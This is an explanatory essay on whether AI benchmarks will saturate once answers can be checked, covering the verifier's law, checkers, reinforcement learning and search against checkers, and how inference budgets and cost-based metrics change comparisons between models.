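# Whether All Benchmarks Will Saturate Once AI Answers Can Be Checked, and What Budget Limits Change

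## What benchmarks, checkable answers and budgets are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematics problems, and for nearly all of them a grader can quickly tell whether a proposed answer is right. AI systems have reached top scores on many such benchmarks, and some researchers expect them to do so on nearly all, because they think AI will eventually do any solvable task whose answers are easy to check. Others reply that a score means little unless we know how much money or computing went into it, or that people can keep writing new benchmarks that are hard for models.

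Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A hard sudoku may take a person an hour to solve, because so many digits look possible in each cell, but checking the finished grid for repeated digits in any row, column or box takes seconds. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls this gap the asymmetry of verification in his blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" is that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Some tasks don't have this gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For other tasks, checking an answer is harder than proposing one. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years.

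### Ceilings, saturation and stagnation

The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score that any system could attain. It can be below 100% because benchmark writers make mistakes. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let a language model attempt each of 128 grade-school word problems 10,000 times. Even when a problem counted as solved if any attempt matched the official answer, the model scored below 100% because one official answer was wrong.

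People call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near its ceiling or when it no longer tells them apart. Often both are true. On MMLU, a widely used exam that ranges from chemistry to law, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and differences that small could be random noise, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. But a benchmark can meet one condition without the other. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a survey of 60 benchmarks, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if it meets both. Models that all beat people may still differ measurably from one another, so matching human performance is not enough.

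Their test for "no longer tells apart" compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The five leading models count as tied when

s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n]

where n stands for the effective number of questions. The right-hand side is the largest gap that chance would commonly produce between equally good models. Akhtar and colleagues set n to the square root of the real number of questions, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. That choice carries a lot of weight. Take a benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the top model scores 93% and the fifth 88%. With n at 100, any gap under about 8 points is a tie, so the benchmark has lost its power to separate the leaders. With n at the full 10,000, the threshold drops to 0.8 points and the same five-point gap is decisive.

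Models can also have similar scores that are all far below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and it may end when a new kind of model arrives. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say this happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Scores that have stopped rising are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark has nothing left to measure. Stagnation is hard to tell from saturation because nobody knows most benchmarks' true ceilings. The survey uses the best score so far as a stand-in, which can make a stagnant benchmark look saturated.

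If the tasks were sound and covered the skill in question, a benchmark at its ceiling means that models have mastered that skill, so saturation isn't bad news in itself.

### What a checker can establish

A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. Many papers call this a "verifier". In the argument about saturation, a task is checkable if it has a checker that is reliable and takes few enough resources to be practical.

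The simplest checker is an answer key, which can make a task checkable that wasn't before. A competition mathematics problem may be hard to judge without a key, but anyone who has one can quickly mark a final answer. The key shows whether an answer matches the stored one, not whether the reasoning was sound, so a lucky guess passes. Literal matching can also fail a good answer. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives an example in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. When it looked into a low score on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a researcher there found that the grading had penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

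For software, the usual checker is a test program. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bug reports from public Python projects and then runs each project's tests on the repaired code. A repair passes if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. This shows that the code behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover. If the code has a bug outside those cases, the checker accepts a wrong answer as correct, which is called a false acceptance. Tests can also reject working solutions. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found this problem in many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models failed most often.

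A formal proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee. Lean, the best-known one in AI research, is a language in which a mathematician or a model writes a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check that each step follows from the one before. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal theorem holds, but someone still has to check that it is the theorem people meant to prove. Few tasks outside mathematics and software come with a formal statement.

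When no program can check an answer, evaluators use a judge with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, an AI model grades answers using rubrics that physicians designed. RAND, an American research organisation, found that a language model with a single rubric matched or beat the accuracy of non-expert human graders in several cases. However, a judge's approval shows only that the answer looked right to that judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to spend computing when checks are imperfect, reports that polling more AI judges can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges share blind spots. Evaluators still calibrate AI judges against human experts, who are slow and expensive.

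### Checking by the grader and checking by the solver

Some "verifiably correct" answers can be checked by the solver, and others only by the grader. A model solving a sudoku can test each grid against the rules, which are part of the puzzle, and submit only one that passes. In a history exam, only the grader can check the answers, because only the grader has the key. Both tasks are easy to mark and make good benchmarks. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes the two cases by whether the check needs "privileged information", meaning information that is not in the problem, such as the official answer. According to the post, checking an answer to a competition mathematics problem without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem.

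This difference determines whether a model can raise its score by spending more. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem in Lean on any one attempt. If it makes 250 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. The model can check each proof in Lean and submit one that passes, so spending 250 times as much raises its chance of success from 1% to about 92%. Now suppose that the task is an exam question with the same 1% chance per attempt. The right answer is probably among the 250, but the model has no way to recognise it. If it picks one at random, its chance of being right is still 1%. If it submits its most frequent answer, it will very likely submit a wrong answer that came up more often than the right one.

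Brown and colleagues measured this gap by giving a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics questions with short final answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage (the share of problems that at least one attempt solves) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. To choose one answer per problem without the answer key, they tried majority voting and a model trained to score answers. The better method's score rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. A more recent study, *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), found a similar shortfall with 16 attempts per problem. On its harder set of 441 problems, a method for selecting answers closed about an eighth of the gap between majority voting and full coverage.

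Whether test programs make an answer checkable depends on who may run them. In the same 2024 experiments, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The 56% figure depends on using the benchmark's own tests to pick a correct answer from the 250 candidates. An evaluator normally keeps those tests for the final marking, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such tests.

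The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured what happens when the solver sees the grader's verdicts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models resubmit answers to 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions across many disciplines. In one condition the models learned only that the system had saved their answer, and in the other they learned whether it was right. Resubmission added 9.3 percentage points without feedback on correctness and 25.2 points with it. The 9.3-point figure overstates the gain because the scoring gave credit if any submission was correct, even one the model later abandoned.

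Feedback made less difference elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, the gains were 12.7 points without it and 16.0 with it. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect, though with only 12 problems they could easily have missed a real effect. A plausible reason for the smaller gap in software is that the models could run code and catch some of their own errors, whereas on Humanity's Last Exam they had nothing to test an answer against.

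A model can build its own check. Given a plain-language description of a program, it can write tests and search for code that passes them. It can also break a problem into parts, some of which may be easier to check than the whole. These checks are weaker than the grader's because the model may misread the description and write the wrong tests.

### Tokens, budgets and harnesses

Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies charge for their models by the token, so tokens are the natural unit for measuring a model's usage. A full count covers everything the model reads and writes, including the reasoning it produces before it answers.

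Inference is the stage at which a trained model produces output from an input. Inference compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation used at that stage. A developer can spread the cost of training a model over everyone who later uses it, but Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, notes in a post on inference scaling that inference costs can rise only so far before the model stops being useful. A model can use more inference compute on a task by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argues that performance depends more and more on inference compute as models become more capable, and that a single score therefore leaves out a good deal.

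A budget is the most tokens, money or time a system may spend on a task or a whole benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues put the typical budget at 64,000 tokens per question for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 million for FrontierMath and up to about 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The unit used to set the budget can change which system does better. In 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than a DeepSeek model when both had the same number of attempts, but DeepSeek did better at equal cost. Five attempts per problem with DeepSeek solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with Claude solved 26.70% for $51.

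A harness is the software that gives a model tools and memory and lets it retry a task. The UK institute's harness, for instance, replaced the earlier part of a long session with a summary once the text passed 130,000 tokens, and allowed up to 999 submissions. A poor harness can waste a large budget or keep a model from using it. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, whose grading was too strict about decimals. After Anthropic repaired the grading and the faulty tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%, which showed that the benchmark was much closer to its ceiling than the first score suggested.

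Evaluators also have a budget, separate from the solver's, for writing the tasks, building the checkers, running the models and marking the results. Automated benchmarks became popular partly because they cost evaluators little. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends them as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Harder benchmarks lose some of that advantage. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI expects the successors to today's saturated tests to take more time and money to create. One of Epoch AI's projects collects mathematics problems that no human has solved but whose solutions a program can check, and such problems are hard to find.

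When an evaluator pays for the solver's tokens, the evaluator's budget limits the solver's. On SWE-Bench Pro, the UK institute allowed 30 million tokens per attempt and ran ten attempts on each of 100 tasks, or up to 30 billion tokens for one model on one benchmark. Few evaluators can afford that. Most set a lower limit, so a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

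## The case that every checkable task will be solved

Jason Wei published the argument in July 2025 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. According to Kim (2025), in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, Wei had helped create OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. His "verifier's law" combines two claims, that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check.

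The claim that AI will solve every checkable task is much stronger than the claim about training, which could be true even if AI never solved some of those tasks. Fast progress in mathematics and programming supports the claim about training, but it can't show that AI will solve every checkable task.

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Chess players agree on whether a position is checkmate, but readers disagree about which of two poems is better.
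2. Fast to check: a verdict takes a few seconds. The tests for a short program run in that time, while a trial of a new drug takes years.
3. Scalable to check: many solutions can go through the checker at once. A thousand computers can test a thousand programs, but a laboratory with one furnace has to try new alloys in turn.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution. Lean's verdict on a formal proof does. A customer's rating of a support call may depend on the customer's mood.
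5. Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Two ways of packing the same boxes can be ranked by the size of the crate they need.

According to Wei, almost all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. Most lack continuous reward because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many questions produces a continuous score. A model that gets 340 questions out of 1,000 right is measurably better than one that gets 330.

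Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar account in November 2025. He argues in *Verifiability* that traditional software automates what a programmer can specify, while neural networks automate what someone can verify, because a network can practise such a task. To practise, the model must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts, and an automated process must be able to reward each one. Wei's list doesn't include the ability to start again, and some tasks with clear outcomes don't allow it. A company can tell whether its merger made money, but it can't undo the merger and try another way. Karpathy also claims less than Wei does. He predicts rapid progress on verifiable tasks, possibly beyond the best human experts, but doesn't predict that AI will solve all of them.

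### Training against a checker

One reason to expect checkable tasks to be solved is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A developer collects many tasks that have checkers. The model attempts each task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and the checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The process repeats with the adjusted model.

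In one common version, the algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same task:

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(aᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt aᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇ log p(aᵢ) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each failing one a push of −0.25. If all eight fail, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, which is a serious problem when success is very rare.

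Wei's properties make this loop more effective. Fast checks that can run in parallel let the developer make many adjustments, and when the verdicts have little noise, most of those adjustments go in the right direction. If no attempt passes, a continuous reward still scores a near miss above a hopeless attempt.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise success, not examples from people who can already do the task well, so the argument also covers tasks beyond human ability. The argument's weak point is the checker, because training rewards any answer the checker accepts, including wrong ones.

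### Searching against a checker

A system can also use a checker while it works on a single problem, without changing the model's weights. Wei's example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, which searched for the smallest regular hexagon that holds 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1. A proposed packing consists of two coordinates and an angle for each small hexagon, or 33 numbers in all. A program checks that none of the 55 pairs of small hexagons overlap and that all 11 lie inside the outer hexagon, then measures the outer hexagon's side.

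The user gives AlphaEvolve a scoring program and a simple, even crude, starting program. For example, the later system described in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which was tested on the same problem, starts from a fixed grid inside a hexagon of side 8, about twice the size needed. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the best programs so far, and the model writes altered versions of them. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores each new version and uses the best ones in the next round.

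For problems like this one, the evolving programs are search methods, not packings. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe giving each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement found so far. One slow and expensive call to the language model can therefore set off millions of cheap trials. The score to minimise was

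s + Σ area(Pᵢ ∩ Pⱼ)

where s is the size of the outer shape and the sum is the total overlap between pieces. The search can pass through slightly illegal packings on its way to a good one, because an overlap only worsens the score. Georgiev and colleagues chose the penalty so that the search could not settle on a packing with overlaps.

They also found that a continuous score can make a large difference. In a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, presumably because it rewarded moving two cylinders closer before they touched.

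AlphaEvolve packed 11 hexagons into a larger one with a side of about 3.931. The previous record, set in 2015, was about 3.943, according to R&D World. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system was tried on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

People designed AlphaEvolve's search loop, and the language model only proposes programs within it. AI does more of the work in newer systems. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an AI agent runs the whole search and a checker scores what it finds.

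Search and training reinforce each other because a better-trained model proposes better candidates. When Georgiev and colleagues compared two language models on a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

### Making a task checkable

Wei treats writing answer keys and test programs as preparation that makes a task easy to check. This work may be slow and expensive, but it has to be done only once. If it costs P and each check costs c, the average cost per attempt over N attempts is P/N + c. An expert might charge $1,000 to write and solve a hard question, but that fee comes to one cent per attempt over 100,000 attempts.

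Preparation doesn't always remove the work of checking an answer. In Wei's example, the task is to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous players would be enough to check many answers, but someone would still have to look up an obscure name.

Writing a checker can also take far longer than writing an answer key. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of scientists using the same system, describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would lead to valid solutions. This is probably because a published mathematical problem usually states what to maximise or minimise, while scientists may not learn what they want until the system returns a useless solution that scores well.

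The law can apply to more tasks over time, because preparation can make a task that is hard to check today easier to check. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview with the head of Anthropic, argues that more tasks are also verifiable than it seems, because the checkable parts of bigger tasks count.

The effect is especially strong for benchmarks, because writing a benchmark is a form of preparation. Someone who wants to measure a vague skill, such as giving good medical advice, has to decide what counts as success and build a way to mark answers. Developers can then use the same kind of marking as a reward in training. A benchmark's few hundred questions may be too few to train on, but developers can commission thousands more once the marking method exists.

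### From checkable tasks to saturated benchmarks

The inference from Wei's law to benchmarks needs some premises that usually go unstated. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Nearly all popular benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check.
2. If tasks are easy to check, developers can train models on tasks of that kind.
3. Developers will do so for the skills that popular benchmarks measure.
4. With enough training and search, AI will solve any easily checked task that is possible to solve.
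5. Nearly all the tasks in popular benchmarks are possible to solve.
6. Therefore the best models will eventually score near the ceiling on nearly all popular benchmarks.

There is good reason to accept the premise that popular benchmarks are easy to check. Researchers want to run a benchmark on every new model, and Wei points out that one that was slow or contentious to mark would be unlikely to become popular. But this also limits the conclusion, because if researchers avoid measuring skills that are hard to check, AI could saturate every popular benchmark and still lack those skills.

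The premise about training depends on transfer from the questions a model trains on to the questions it is tested on. AlphaEvolve can work directly on the hexagon problem, which is the only one that matters in that case, and Wei notes that "overfitting" to it does no harm. For an exam, however, the developer trains the model on other questions that have answer keys, and the model then has to answer new ones without a key. According to the commentary on Amodei's interview, training does need verification, but the results often carry over to other tasks, though less well. Benchmark questions usually resemble questions that developers can obtain or write, so they don't require much transfer.

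A checkable task can also go untrained because no developer bothers with it. In a 2026 talk summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said that users are "slightly at the mercy" of what the laboratories put into training. His example was chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5. This is a gap in the law as a claim about all tasks. It matters less for popular benchmarks, because developers advertise their scores on them and so have a strong reason to train the skills they test.

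Wei also cites the fact that AI has solved most benchmarks so far as evidence for the law. If that were the only evidence, using the law to predict that future benchmarks will saturate would merely extend the past trend. The two mechanisms add a reason for the trend to continue and indicate where it might break.

### What "possible to solve" means

The argument depends most on the premise that AI will solve any task that is possible to solve and easy to check. The strength of that premise depends on what "possible to solve" means, which Wei doesn't define.

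If "possible" means that AI will be able to solve the task, the law is circular, because it reduces to the claim that AI will solve whatever it will be able to solve. No failure could count against the law, since any task AI failed to solve would be classed as impossible.

It could instead mean only that a correct answer exists. The law would then be a substantial claim, but probably a false one. For example, the prime factors of a very large number exist and are easy to check, but no publicly known method can find them in a practical amount of time.

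A more useful reading is that some person or existing method can solve the task with realistic resources. This reading makes the law neither empty nor obviously false. It also fits most benchmarks, because their authors supply answers that somebody has already found. It doesn't cover benchmarks made of unsolved problems, since nobody can know in advance which of those are possible.

Even on this reading, it is hard to count a failure as a refutation. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for every d, the running total of every d-th term stays between −2 and 2. A computer can check a sequence almost instantly, and mathematicians already knew that the longest one has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 without help and 380 after a hint about the structure to try. The researchers had limited time and thought that other hints might have helped,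 and a defender of the law can always reply that AI will succeed later.

### A law without a date or a price

Wei's law includes no deadline or budget for solving a task. It would hold even if a benchmark took forty years to saturate, or if each answer cost a million dollars. Karpathy's talk has a similar gap. According to Dubach, he thinks everything can be automated eventually and verifiability mainly determines the order.

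Wei separately forecast that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved "in the next few years". According to the commentary on the 2026 interview, Amodei gives a 90% chance of AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and expects AI to do all the verifiable tasks even if that doesn't happen.

Seventeen months after Wei's forecast, progress on the hexagon problem is encouraging, but not all of it has come from language models. In January 2026, researchers lowered AlphaEvolve's 3.9301 to 3.9249 with general-purpose optimisation software, which uses no language model. In February, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) reached 3.9245 in *ImprovEvolve* by having a language model write separate routines for creating, improving and disturbing a packing. A full run took about ten hours on one machine. By May, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box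 Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, had matched that result to four decimal places with the general-purpose software. Friedman credits both groups in his list of record packings, *Hexagons in Hexagons*.

Nobody has shown that 3.9245 is the smallest possible side. For six or more pieces, the solvers that Berthold and colleagues used could generally prove only that the outer shape must have at least the combined area of the pieces. For 11 hexagons, that puts the side at no less than √11, or about 3.317. Wei says the problem has all five properties, but this is true only if the goal is to find a smaller packing than the last one. Wei states the goal as finding the smallest hexagon, and that answer isn't easy to check, because a checker can instantly confirm that a packing is valid and how large it is, but not that no smaller one exists.

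This kind of search has since become cheap. In September 2026, *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reported ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, found with Claude Fable 5.1 on a consumer PC for about $28. They beat the old records by 5% on average, and the website that keeps the records accepted all ten. The starting program beat all ten old records before the evolutionary search changed it, so the old records may have been weak.

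These results fit Wei's forecast, but a few successes can't establish a claim about every such problem, and the forecast period, "the next few years", hasn't ended. The results also can't show whether checkable problems are generally getting cheaper to solve. *EvoX* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve's costs can't be compared directly with those of newer systems because Google DeepMind hasn't published how many rounds of search AlphaEvolve used.

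## The case that a score means little without its budget

Wei's law sets no limit on the budget for a solution. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, argues in a 2026 essay and in his talk on test-time compute that a score without a budget can't show what a model is able to do. In the talk's abstract, he adds that single scores obscure trends that matter for safety.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a grid with one score for each model on each benchmark. Brown described the grid for GPT-5.5 in the No Priors podcast episode *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). On some benchmarks the gain over GPT-5.4 was only a few percentage points, and for a few hours people doubted that the new model was much better. But the grid didn't show that GPT-5.4 thinks for much longer than GPT-5.5 at maximum settings. Brown says GPT-5.5 is a substantial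 improvement when both models have equal thinking time.

Brown's employer sells the model, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but one outside result fits it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The larger gap could also mean only that GPT-5.5 improved more at hacking than at other skills.

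Undisclosed compute can also inflate a system's score. Brown points out that a developer can run a model five times, have a judge pick the best response and report a much higher score without improving the model. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. McFadyen and colleagues found that the public leaderboards for SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, specify no token limits.

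### Running a model until it stops improving

One remedy would be to let every model work until its score stops rising, and then compare the plateaus. Brown says this was practical for GPT-3, which could do little more with $10 million than with $10. Newer models can use far more time. *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides (Brown, 2026), puts the working time of OpenAI's o1 at seconds and that of its successor o3 at minutes. Today's harnesses run for days or weeks. Brown argues that a reasonable test can no longer reach the plateau on some benchmarks.

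If so, nobody knows the limits of what current models can do. The only sure way to find out what an agent can do in a month is to run it for a month, and companies often release new models sooner than that. Brown's example is a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved it in 2026. Brown says that GPT-5.5, which anyone can use, can also disprove it with enough compute and a suitable harness.

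Larger budgets raise scores on some benchmarks more than on others. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the best models were still improving at 100 million tokens in AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a computer network. But according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, every model plateaued within its usual budget on the medical benchmark HealthBench. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

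In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found plateaus among the models released in every half-year he examined, although the peak generally came at a higher token count in later periods. His curves average the best models at each level of token use, so different models make up different parts of a curve. A flat stretch therefore doesn't prove that any single model had stopped improving with more tokens. Brown's claim about distant plateaus holds for some benchmarks, but Brown hasn't shown that plateaus are disappearing in general.

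Brown recommends that evaluators set an explicit budget or plot the score against compute, cost or time. In an interview that The Transcript Desk published as *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, he praises the ARC-AGI benchmarks for plotting their scores this way. He thinks a system that combines several models should get the same budget as a single model. Where a full test costs too much, he suggests running it up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest of the curve, though he says there is little research on how to do this. The projection can be badly wrong if the curve flattens just beyond the last measured point.

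### Buying accuracy with retries

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) warned in *AI Agents That Matter* that maximising accuracy alone can lead to unbounded cost. They were writing about agents, systems in which a language model uses tools and works through many steps. If a task comes with a checker, a developer can have the agent retry until an answer passes. The paper cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, which solved close to 0% of problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Doubling the score took about a thousand times as many attempts.

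Kapoor and colleagues tested how much of the reported progress came from retries. They took three published agents that debug their code or reflect on their mistakes, and ran them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 for a program up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than this simple method. Two agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

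They conclude that evaluators must control for cost even if they care only about finding good designs, because otherwise they may credit a clever design with gains that came from trying again. They leave open whether elaborate agents would be worth their cost on harder problems. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that in competitive programming, independent attempts still often matched or beat agents at a fraction of the cost. Competitive programming has reliable tests that are easy to run, which favours retrying.

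### Score as a function of spending

Tom Cunningham gives exact definitions in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Let s(x) be the score a system gets when it spends x, which can stand for money, tokens or time. The graph of s(x) is the score curve, and evaluators can summarise it in several ways:

- Score at fixed spending, s(x₀): choose a budget x₀ and report each system's score there. Most published results take this form.
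- Score at the plateau: report the score at the point where further spending adds almost nothing. If the curve never flattens, this number doesn't exist.
- Spending at a fixed score, s⁻¹(s₀): choose a target score s₀ and report the least spending that reaches it. If the system never reaches the target, there is no finite answer.

If every curve of score against budget flattens early, the score at a moderate fixed budget is enough for most purposes. How the curves are summarized matters when they keep rising or cross each other.

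Take an invented benchmark of 200 tasks, eight of which have faulty answer keys, so that the ceiling is 96%. Two models, Swift and Deep, get these scores:

| Spending per task | Swift | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 52% | 11% |
| $1 | 71% | 43% |
| $10 | 78% | 75% |
| $100 | 79% | 94% |
| $1,000 | 79% | 95% |

At $1 per task, or $200 in all, Swift is far ahead but still well below the ceiling. Raising the budget to $100 per task, or $20,000 in all, puts Deep far ahead and within two points of the ceiling. If each model's score rises by a constant amount per doubling of spending between rows, the curves cross at about $15 per task.

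The winner also depends on which of the other summaries is used. Deep has the higher plateau, at 95% against Swift's 79%. Reaching a score of 75% costs about $4 per task with Swift and $10 with Deep. Only Deep can reach 90%, at about $62 per task.

So whether a test is saturated depends on the budget as well as the score. Deep saturates this test only from about $100 per task. Even then, the test still separates Deep from Swift, so it would meet Akhtar and colleagues' full definition of saturation only once several models were close to the ceiling. It might still rank those models at $1 per task. AISI has used a low budget for this purpose on its hacking tasks, where it estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a person would need. METR quotes AISI's explanation that without a cap of 2.5 million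 tokens, success rates would be too high for it to calculate the time horizons.

Calling a benchmark "unsaturated" also means little without stating the budget. A model that scores 43% at $1 per task may be unable to saturate the benchmark, or it may just need a larger budget.

How the budget is divided among tasks also matters. For 200 tasks, a limit of $10 per task and a shared pool of $2,000 allow the same maximum spending. With the pool, a system that spends $1 on each of 150 easy tasks has $37 left for each of the other 50.

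In real tests too, the leading model can change with the budget. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens per question. At 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B led on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with 62.4%, while GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 92.3%, 12 points ahead of the next-best model.

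Some of these reversals reflect how wordy the models are more than how well they reason, because a model that ran out of tokens before answering got no credit. On the competition problems of MATH-500, GPT-OSS had the highest score at 4,096 tokens, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems that all four models had finished. Models also sometimes answered a question correctly at one budget and incorrectly at a higher one. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found this on 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, even after they set aside unfinished answers.

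### Cost per success

Another approach is to combine cost and accuracy in one number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost per success of a model on a problem as

v = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/R of them on average to get its first correct answer. A model that charges $0.20 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time therefore costs $0.80 per success. If R is zero, the cost is infinite.

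The formula assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer, but it leaves out the cost of checking. Suppose one model charges $0.01 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, while another charges $0.95 and succeeds 95% of the time. Both cost $1 per success. If checking each answer costs $0.10, the first model's cost per success rises to $11 and the second's to about $1.11. In *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, recommends counting human review, retries and rework for this reason. The arithmetic supports her advice whenever checking is costly, though the advice also suits OpenAI as a seller of expensive models.

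Cost per success can mislead when averaged over a benchmark. At $0.10 per task, Swift costs about $0.19 per success, far less than Deep does at any budget, but Swift can't solve the hardest fifth of the tasks however much is spent. Erol and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the cost for each task separately. They also assume that a human expert is available whenever the model would cost more, which keeps the average finite.

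On that basis, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1 at adding two-digit numbers. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, o1 lowered the expected cost to $2.85 per problem, while Llama left it at $15.33, presumably because the expert still had to do most of the work.

### Tokens, dollars or hours

Budgets are commonly measured in tokens, money or time, and these units can give opposite impressions of the same model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used a third as many tokens on a set of coding tasks as the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It still cost about 15% more, partly because OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra. On a broader set of tests, Astra produced 54.3 million tokens, against a median of 72.6 million for comparable models, according to Artificial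 Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. But it took 19.2 minutes per task, against a median of 12.6.

Token counts don't change when a company changes its prices, which makes them good for repeating an experiment or tracking how one model's score changes with its budget. They are worse for comparing models, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Token counts also leave out other expenses. METR's note says that spending should ideally include all costs, such as the cost of running an experiment that the agent designs.

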